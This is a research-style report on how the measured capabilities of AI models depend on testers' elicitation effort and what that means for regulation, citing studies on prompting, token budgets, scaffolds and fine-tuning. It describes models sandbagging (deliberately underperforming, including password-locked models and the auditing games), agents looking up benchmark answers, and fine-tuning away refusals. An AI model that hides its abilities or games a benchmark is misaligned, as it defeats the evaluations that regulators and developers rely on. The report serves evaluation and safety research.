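# Elicitation standards for AI capability evaluations in regulation, and who should carry them out

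## Capability evaluations and why their results depend on the tester's effort

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. In debates about regulating advanced AI, the term mostly refers to tests in dangerous domains, which check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out complex work without human direction. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, as do some governments and outside organisations. The results inform decisions about release and the safeguards a developer has to put in place.

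A model's score on a capability evaluation depends partly on the people testing it. Elicitation is the technical work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, by writing better prompts, adding tools, allowing more computation or training the model further. Testers who do little elicitation tend to get lower scores than those who do a lot. A law or company policy that relies on capability evaluations therefore has to account for the testers' effort as well as the score.

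### A hacking task, from prompt to score

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) divides an evaluation into several elements. The most relevant here are the task, the metric that turns the output into a number, and the subject under test, which is the AI system with its settings, tools and computing budget.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which human teams look for a flaw in a deliberately vulnerable system and exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. In one task, MOTP ("multiple one-time password"), the model is told to capture the flag on a server at a given address and is given a list of files it can use, including the source code of the server's login page. The code has two weaknesses. One file contains the username and password in plain text (both are "admin").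 Another, which checks the one-time passwords, uses a loose comparison, so a true-or-false value can pass in place of the correct password. A model that spots both weaknesses can log in and read the flag.

A language model only produces text, so testers use a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. In Cybench, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a Linux machine and adds the output to the model's memory, and the model writes its next command. The memory holds the original prompt and the last three rounds. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches the maximum number of rounds. An answer scores 1 if it is the correct flag and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues put a dummy flag in the model's copy of the files and the real one on the server, so the model cannot get the real flag just by reading its files. They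 also wrote intermediate questions that allow partial credit. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o could not name the file with the faulty password check but still produced the flag.

Cybench's overall score is the share of tasks solved, but even with the tasks fixed, testers choose how many submissions to allow and how many runs to average. The original Cybench agent stopped at its first submission. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacking and defending AI agents, used a 39-task version, allowed three submissions per task and averaged the results of three runs. A score of 40% therefore means something slightly different in each set-up.

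### What other tests and audits measure

A model that can break into a server will not necessarily do so unasked, and a propensity test checks whether it would. A tester might give the model routine office work on a network with a poorly protected server and watch whether it breaks in. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats both capability and propensity tests as necessary, because the likelihood of harm depends on what a system can do and what it tends to do.

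A safeguard test measures how well a developer's protections hold. In the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, testers measure maximal capability before the developer adds its guardrails and run safeguard evaluations afterwards. If the public version of a model refuses to attack the MOTP server, that is a good result for the safeguard, but it isn't evidence about whether the model has the skill to carry out the attack.

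A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its stated rules. An auditor can do this from records and staff interviews without running a model, and a developer whose policy requires only weak tests can pass by running them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for broader audits, in which outside experts with access to confidential information verify a company's safety claims and judge its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice. These auditors could define their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. But such an audit covers a whole organisation, and a capability evaluation would be only part of its evidence.

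### From a score to a decision

Many large developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test for dangerous capabilities and how they respond to the results. Each framework centres on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives a typical threshold: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

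No test measures that directly, so testers use indirect measures. As the Forum describes common practice, a developer may start with a simple comparison between the new model and an older one it already considers safe. If the new model scores lower, that can be enough. Otherwise, testers look at "bottlenecks", the skills that experts think keep most people from causing severe harm, and often use human expert performance as the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold on every bottleneck, they may simulate much of an attack from end to end, with some participants using the model and others working without it. In practice, testers don't always follow this order.

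When a model reaches the threshold, some frameworks name the safeguards that the developer must have in place, and others call for a second risk assessment once the safeguards are working. The most visible effect for the public may be that the model declines certain requests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes this measure for models with strong hacking or biology skills. A developer may also hold back the release or stop training until it has dealt with the risk.

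In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reduce capability evaluation to four steps: identify the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it succeeds. They also point out a usually unstated assumption that if testers cannot get the model to do the tasks, it lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

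If a model returns the MOTP flag without having seen the solution in its training data, it can do this task, and no later test will change that. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions partly to avoid solutions the model had already seen. A contest puzzle resembles only part of a real attack, so concluding that the model could hack a company takes further argument.

Now suppose the model fails the task. It may not understand the flaw in the code. It may also have refused because the request looked like a crime, used up its rounds, or submitted a wrong guess without checking it. A bug in the scaffold may have cut off half the instructions. The score is 0 in every case, but only the first reflects a limit of the model. A different prompt or a few hours of repair work might turn some of the others into a 1. A failure is therefore evidence of inability only to the extent that the testers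 have looked for the other causes and removed them.

Testers' effort matters for regulation mainly because of under-elicitation, which is when a test result falls below what the model could achieve because the testers did too little or the model held back. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured performance and what better elicitation would reach. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) already noted in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, as one of the limits of evaluation, that models sometimes have capabilities researchers do not know about. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really a claim about one testing configuration. They audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law, and found that only about a fifth of the full-text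 articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. This finding is about academic publishing, and developers' own safety tests may be better documented.

Sources seem to disagree about how much a failure proves when testers have worked hard. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. In its taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum says that maximal capability evaluations help to find the upper bound. The two positions are closer than they look, because the Forum ties the bound to a specific threat, such as a person who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power or data to train it much further. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart accept that something like this may be defensible for misuse. Testers can have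 advantages that the public lacks, including a version of the model without safety training, and if they still fail, a less well-equipped outsider will probably fail too.

When a model might cause harm by acting on its own, testers have no outside user whose efforts they can compare with their own. They would have to get close to the model's true limit, and they have no good way of knowing when they are there. So testers who work hard can support the claim that a model will not get a novice with a stolen copy past a given step, at least for a while, but the claim that the model cannot do something at all is much harder to support. The *Singapore Consensus* says that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

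Testers' effort may not be enough if a model deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues mathematically that no behavioural test can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one, however hard the testers push it. The argument concerns an idealised model that knows which differences its evaluator can detect. It does not establish that any existing model can keep up a perfect imitation, and Mahran allows that a sharper evaluator may catch an imperfect one. Still, a standard based on effort alone assumes that the model is not hiding its abilities perfectly.

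### An invented example

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual ways of raising a score, including better prompts, tools such as a command line, several attempts with the best one kept, and scaffolds. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here to improve its performance on the kind of task in the test. A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "low-refusal" models for much the same thing.

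In a hypothetical case, a rule requires a developer to delay release and add safeguards if its model solves at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks. Three teams test the same model.

| Team | Method | Tasks solved | Score | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public version, plain prompt, one attempt | 4 of 40 | 10% | Release goes ahead |
| B | Helpful-only version, scaffold with a command line | 14 of 40 | 35% | Release goes ahead |
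| C | Helpful-only version, fine-tuned on similar tasks, better scaffold, longer running time | 24 of 40 | 60% | Delay and stronger safeguards |

All three teams can test the same model and report their results honestly, but whether the release goes ahead depends on which method the rule accepts. If the rule does not specify a method, the developer can choose Team A's, which is the cheapest and the only one that lets it sell the product.

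Team C's result shows that Team A's has an elicitation gap of at least 50 percentage points. The true gap could be larger, since a fourth team might find a method that reaches 70%. A regulator could lower the line to allow for this, but would find it hard to choose a sensible margin without some idea of the gap's size. A line at 30%, for example, would be below Team B's result but still above Team A's. The spread in the table is invented, but AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would.

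The right level of effort depends on the misuse actor, meaning the person or group in the risk scenario, with a given level of skill, money and time. The rule therefore need not always demand Team C's method. If the worry is an amateur typing requests into the public product, Team A's set-up may be closer to what that person could do, although a single plain attempt poorly represents someone who keeps trying. If the worry is a criminal group that steals the model and trains it further, the 10% figure is badly misleading.

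It also matters who does the elicitation. The developer knows its model best and can change anything about it, but it has a commercial interest in a low score. An independent evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, reaches its own conclusions but usually has to work with whatever access the developer grants. A government institute can add expertise on national security risks, which AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists among the particular strengths of state-backed testers. Anyone drafting a rule of this kind has to decide how much elicitation to require before a low score counts in a model's favour, and which of these testers should have to do it.

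## How evaluators bring out a model's capabilities, and how much the methods change the result

Evaluators can raise a model's score substantially without changing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Most methods for doing this need only ordinary paid access to the model, so people who want to misuse it can apply them too.

### Prompts and worked examples

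The easiest method is to change the text the model receives, which usually takes hours rather than weeks. A tester can explain the tools properly, ask the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), or put a few solved problems before the real one (few-shot prompting).

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much such methods improve performance. Ten points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten points on a quiz, so to compare gains across tests, they converted each gain into training computation. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with a better prompt, and a model without that prompt would need C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that, on this test, the prompt raises the score as much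 as training the model with five times the computation would.

Worked examples improved results on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, by as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would have, and by less on other tests. Step-by-step reasoning was equivalent to more than 9 times the compute on many tests. Most of the techniques in the survey, which also covered tools, scaffolds and some fine-tuning, were equivalent to more than 5 times. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and often they could only calculate a lower bound. A gain on one test is also weak evidence of gains on others, whereas extra training tends to improve results broadly.

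The figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so telling a model to do so probably adds much less. Bad instructions can still lower performance. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that one benchmark's prompt told agents not to guess, and that Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the right information. Once the instructions are accurate and give the model no reason to hold back, a tester will usually gain more from the other methods than from further rewording.

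### Repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails a task once may solve it on the next try. If its chance of success on each try is p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, ten tries give about an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred tries give about 87%. A second hundred tries adds only about 12 percentage points.

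The formula applies to one task at a time. A model that averages 2% over a set of tasks might have a 2% chance on each, in which case a hundred tries at each would solve most of the set. It might also solve one task in fifty every time and the rest never, in which case extra tries would change nothing.

Testers don't know p and have to estimate it. They could run the task n times, count the successes c, and put c/n into the formula, but on average this gives too low a figure when k is more than 1. The standard estimator, called pass@k, is the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from the n, that contain at least one success:

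pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k),

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items from a. With ten runs and one success, for example, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 126 of them miss the successful run. Pass@5 is therefore 50%, while putting 10% into the first formula gives only 41%.

The estimator needs at least k runs per task, so estimating the chance of success within a hundred tries takes at least a hundred runs. Even if a model fails all hundred, the usual 95% confidence limit allows a true success rate of almost 3% per try. At that rate, someone with a hundred more tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

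Counting a task as solved if any try succeeds is the right measure of risk when each try takes little time and money, failed tries do no harm to the person misusing the model, and that person can tell which try worked. Much hacking meets these conditions, because attackers can test a program on their own copy of the target and see whether it breaks in. It is a poor measure for someone who needs weeks in a laboratory to check each answer, or for an intruder who sets off an alarm on the third try. In those cases, testers should count only the first answer or the one the model would pick, or allow only as many tries as the person could realistically make.

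In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a model to know whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the model learned after each submission whether it was correct, and by 9.3 when it did not. Both figures count a task as solved if any submission was right. In runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests when the researchers counted only the first or last submission. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a medical test, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

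### Longer reasoning and larger token budgets

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. To raise the cap, testers need more money, software that can keep a long run going, and a way around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. For the last of these, they usually use compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its record with a summary.

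*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

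AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later analysis, converts such results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of hacking task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI has put the longest task in its suite at 12 hours, so the figure probably comes from extending the fitted curve past the data. A separate exercise supports the rise itself. *The Last Ones* is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

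The budget also affected how fast the models seemed to be improving. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A regulator who tracks progress with a small fixed budget could therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

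Returns do diminish. On AISI's hacking tasks each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so every further step takes twice as many tokens as the one before. Even so, McFadyen and colleagues found all ten models they examined still improving at 50 million tokens. Results on other subjects vary a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues compared budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones, averaging over six models:

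| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
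| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models had levelled off within a budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

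More reasoning can also lower accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, and higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of the runs where they compared settings. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of the reasoning setting rather than assume the highest is best.

Testers must also decide whether to spend a budget on one long run or several short ones. At the largest budgets, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs beat a single long one on Humanity's Last Exam by 61% to 42%, counting a question as solved if any run succeeded. On FrontierMath the difference was only 65% to 63%, and three of the newer models did better with the single long run. Short runs seem to help only when each is long enough to make meaningful progress, which took nearly the whole budget on the mathematics and software tests.

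To decide when to stop testing, Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, for each of several budgets. The cost per success falls at first, then rises as extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is sensible for a tester watching expenses, but a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay more. To find out what that attacker could do, testers have to keep raising the budget until the success rate nearly stops improving.

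### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold, also called a harness, takes programming skill and often weeks of work to build. The first tools added to it matter most, because a model can't attack a server unless it can run commands.

METR (2024) tried to measure the gains from better scaffolds as part of an experiment on post-training enhancements, which are improvements made to a model after its main training. It used 195 tasks, mostly in programming, research and question answering, that it had kept out of its development work. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 5% of them. OpenAI's later training, which taught the model to follow instructions, raised this to 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the most promising of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, an increase too small to rule out chance. METR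 tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently as an agent.

Later results only partly support this. METR's agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, but in 2026 AISI's hacking agents were still improving at a hundred times that budget. On scaffolds alone, METR (2026) found much the same as before. It compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither product clearly enabled Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 to complete longer tasks than METR's scaffolds did, and a preliminary run of Claude Code with four times the tokens barely changed the result.

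*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a much larger effect from comparing three scaffolds and five models on general office-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points when runs hit by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were included. The weakest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, and reasoning was turned off for every model. The true effect of scaffold design may well be smaller than 28 points, but Starace found gaps of at least 10 points for most of the models.

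GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses on the same games, published on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% under one and 99.9% under the other.

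The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compact long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

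ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and for that purpose Astra's 62.7% is the right number. For a tester who wants to know what a customer could get out of the model, 99.9% is closer, because customers can use OpenAI's features too. Many reports, including TNW's, mistakenly compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%.

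Some scaffolds raise scores mainly because they make a model compute more. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), another study using ARC-AGI-3, the better-scoring scaffolds also used more tokens in every configuration, so the effect of the scaffold is hard to separate from the effect of the extra computation. However, extra computation cannot explain Astra's result, because Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the game and setting combinations it solved under both harnesses.

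*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, guesses that a model without a loop, tools or memory can do almost nothing, that a few basic parts help enormously, and that further additions help less. This would fit much of the evidence above. On this view, METR saw little change because it compared scaffolds that already had the basics, while ARC Prize's Standard harness does not provide a kind of memory that Astra relies on. The study did not measure this pattern, however, and Starace's results fit it less well.

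Stronger models sometimes gain less from elicitation, but not always. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), where strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, the benefit shrank as the receiving model improved. Starace had predicted the same pattern, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from repeated short runs and more from large budgets. Testers therefore can't assume that a method that made no difference last year will make none now.

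### Reading transcripts and repairing failures

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's messages, its commands and their results. Reading it shows why a run failed. Some failures are spurious, meaning they are easy to fix and reveal little about the model's ability. Reading transcripts takes patience more than special access, though often only the developer can see the model's private reasoning.

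The two-harness result for Astra originated in this kind of work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's failed games in July 2026. They noticed that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra under both kinds of harness make the explanation more credible, although they involved a different model.

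Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search their logs and found errors that made some scores too high and others too low. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, which inflated their scores. One scaffold had leaked test data to the model, so the researchers discarded its results. In its comparison with Claude Code and Codex, METR rescored some correct answers that its scoring software had rejected because they contained spaces or line breaks.

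More elicitation work helps a lot while a model keeps making the same avoidable mistake, and helps less once each remaining failure has its own cause. But a new model or scaffold brings new mistakes. For example, METR saw GPT-5 in Codex end its runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user.

### METR's guidelines as a working protocol

METR (2024) arranged these methods in order in its guidelines for capability elicitation. Evaluators try out methods on a development set of tasks and use a test set for the final score.

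1. They start with a model that has had at least basic fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available.
2. They run it on the development tasks, read the failures and address the most important causes.
3. They repeat this until they meet the stopping rule.
4. They run the test tasks once they have finished developing, and repair only certain kinds of failure.
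5. They write a report explaining every run that fell short of the best possible score.

Steps 2 and 4 depend on sorting failures into three types:

| Type | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model submits without checking, with plenty of budget left | Repair all of them | Repair and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Make an honest attempt to fix | Leave as failures |
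| Trade-off | Careful checking uses up the token budget | Fix the main ones, or treat as spurious | Leave as failures, unless treated as spurious |

METR describes two signs that help identify spurious failures caused by a model's habits. An attentive person without expert knowledge should be able to spot and correct them, and they should recur in the same direction, as when a model always gives up too early.

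Evaluators may stop when they have dealt with every spurious failure on the development tasks and every other major type of failure. They may also stop if they have dealt with the five biggest causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. This second option limits the work, and METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish within a month. However, it also lets a team stop while further improvement is still possible, so the resulting score estimates what moderate effort would achieve.

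A developer that wants a low score could label failures "real" to avoid fixing them. To guard against this, METR says an outside reviewer should be able to read the test transcripts and check each label. The evaluators must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to prove them wrong. Outside evaluators may find it hard to make that declaration from their own knowledge alone. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

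METR had not yet used the guidelines in a full evaluation when it published them, and it called its recommendations informed guesses. It also had not tested whether failures really fall into the three proposed types. The guidelines are still useful to a regulator because each step produces something the regulator can inspect.

### Whether heavy tuning overstates ability

An obvious objection to all this effort is that a team spending weeks on 40 hacking tasks may end up with a scaffold containing hints for those tasks. A high score would then be weak evidence of how well the model would do on others.

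Luck also inflates the result when a team tries several scaffolds and reports only the best score. Suppose a team tries ten equally good scaffolds, each giving the model a 30% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. If the runs are independent, the best of the ten will score about 41% on average, which is 11 points above the model's true success rate.

The remedy is for evaluators to do all their tuning and choosing on development tasks, then report the score on held-out tasks, which played no part in either. If the held-out score is much lower than the development score, they have probably overfitted, meaning they tuned the scaffold to particular tasks. METR advises also trying a less specialised scaffold in that case, since overfitting can lower the held-out score. Developers should also keep the held-out tasks and their solutions out of training data, or the model may remember them.

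Where researchers have checked for overfitting, it has sometimes been small. In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the scaffold builders could test their work on only 5% of the tasks, and their scores on those tasks differed from their scores on the full set by an average of about two percentage points. But the builders typically checked their work only five times, and most of the tasks tested reasoning about other people's beliefs. A team that tunes for months on hacking tasks could overfit far more.

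Held-out tasks also have to differ enough from the development tasks. If both sets come from the same hacking competition, a scaffold may do well on each and still fail against a company's network. That possibility seriously weakens a general claim about the model's hacking ability. It matters less when the concern is a group attacking one target, because that group would also tune its scaffold to the target. In that case, a tester who avoids all specialisation could underestimate the danger.

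## What fine-tuning adds when a model refuses or underperforms

Unlike most of the methods described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, usually by training it on a modest amount of material similar to the test. A higher score afterwards can have several causes. The model may have stopped refusing, or it may have learned the format the test expects, such as how to write a command that the scaffold can read. It may be showing an ability that no prompt had brought out, or it may have learned to do something it could not do before.

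Because of that last possibility, a developer can fairly object that a fine-tuned model is not the product it plans to sell. The objection is weak when the weights are public or could be stolen, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model too. It is also weak when the model may be underperforming on purpose, because training has been the most reliable way in experiments so far to get such a model to show what it can do.

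### Demonstrations and rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, testers collect demonstrations (worked examples of the task done well) and train the model to produce similar text. The demonstrations have to come from a person or another model that can already do the task. If a few are enough, training takes little compute.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. Testers supply tasks and a way of scoring attempts, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This works well for capture-the-flag tasks, where a program can check the flag, but poorly for planning laboratory experiments, because nobody can score thousands of plans quickly and reliably. It also takes much more computing than training on worked solutions, since the model has to generate every attempt. If no attempt succeeds and there is no partial credit, every score is zero and the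 model has nothing to learn from.

### Models that perform well only with a password

Testers normally can't check whether they have found everything a model can do, because nobody knows the full extent of its abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models with a known hidden ability. Each model did well at a task if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise performed like a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the score with the password as their target.

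In programming and mathematics, where answers are long, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model little to learn from. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, but training on a subject where the model had not been underperforming did little for the subjects where it had been.

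The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weak model, the locked models often performed well below their scores with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3, which tested for weapons and hacking abilities by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

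Reinforcement learning was less dependable. In one version, the researchers graded 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds, training on the best 64 of 640 in each round. This recovered most of the model's ability to program and to explain faults in code. It did much worse on mathematics because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer to reinforce.

These were small models of around 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained most of them to do the task well before hiding the ability. An ability hidden for some other reason may be harder to reach. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the total was still small.

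*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026).

### The auditing games

In those experiments the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, which a real evaluator would not know. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by AISI with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, had been trained to underperform on some tests unless they received a password, which also counts as sandbagging. The other three were benign, although some had odd habits such as switching languages mid-answer.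 A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours investigating the models without being able to train them. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified one model in five correctly, and said it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Prompting had misled it badly, because changing the prompt raised benign models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. The measurements of internal activity did show strong signs of deception in Cedar on many tests, but the team did not trust them enough to act on them.

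The team then had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on one correct demonstration exposed Cedar's underperformance and helped to clear one of the benign models. However, the team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking tasks, the only ones where it was underperforming, and dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

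Later analysis found that training on a single demonstration of a task restored both sandbagging models to full performance wherever they had been holding back. But benign models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on hard science questions, which the team could not distinguish from sandbagging. A jump after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for a risk assessment, because the tester needs the higher figure whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on demonstrations of the test tasks to remove possible sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it first.

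The training tasks have to be similar to the test tasks. Cedar, which underperformed broadly, gained 17 points on hacking tasks after training on a science question, but Oak gained almost nothing on hacking from training on other subjects. A tester who fine-tunes only on convenient, harmless tasks could miss a model that underperforms only on dangerous ones.

Training the models to stop refusing did not raise any of their scores, and most scores fell. *The Elicitation Game* had found that such training could recover hidden performance. Taylor and colleagues think the results may differ because earlier studies often used training material much closer to the tests.

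The study used a single blue team and covered ten models, counting those in a trial round. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms through its own reasoning, so the success with one demonstration offers testers little reassurance about open-ended work.

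### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The weights were going to be public, so outsiders could do the same, and OpenAI could not stop them or recall the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

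The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser on a mix of public and internal datasets. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a harder, professional-level set for the final test.

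They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had placed below the "High" threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. They also compared the result with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from other developers.

Fine-tuning raised biology scores substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version passed the expert baseline of about 20%. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version stayed below the experts even after training for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and trailed it on the others.

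Training made almost no difference to hacking performance. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, which require a longer chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning and repeated sampling never added more than four points. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores.

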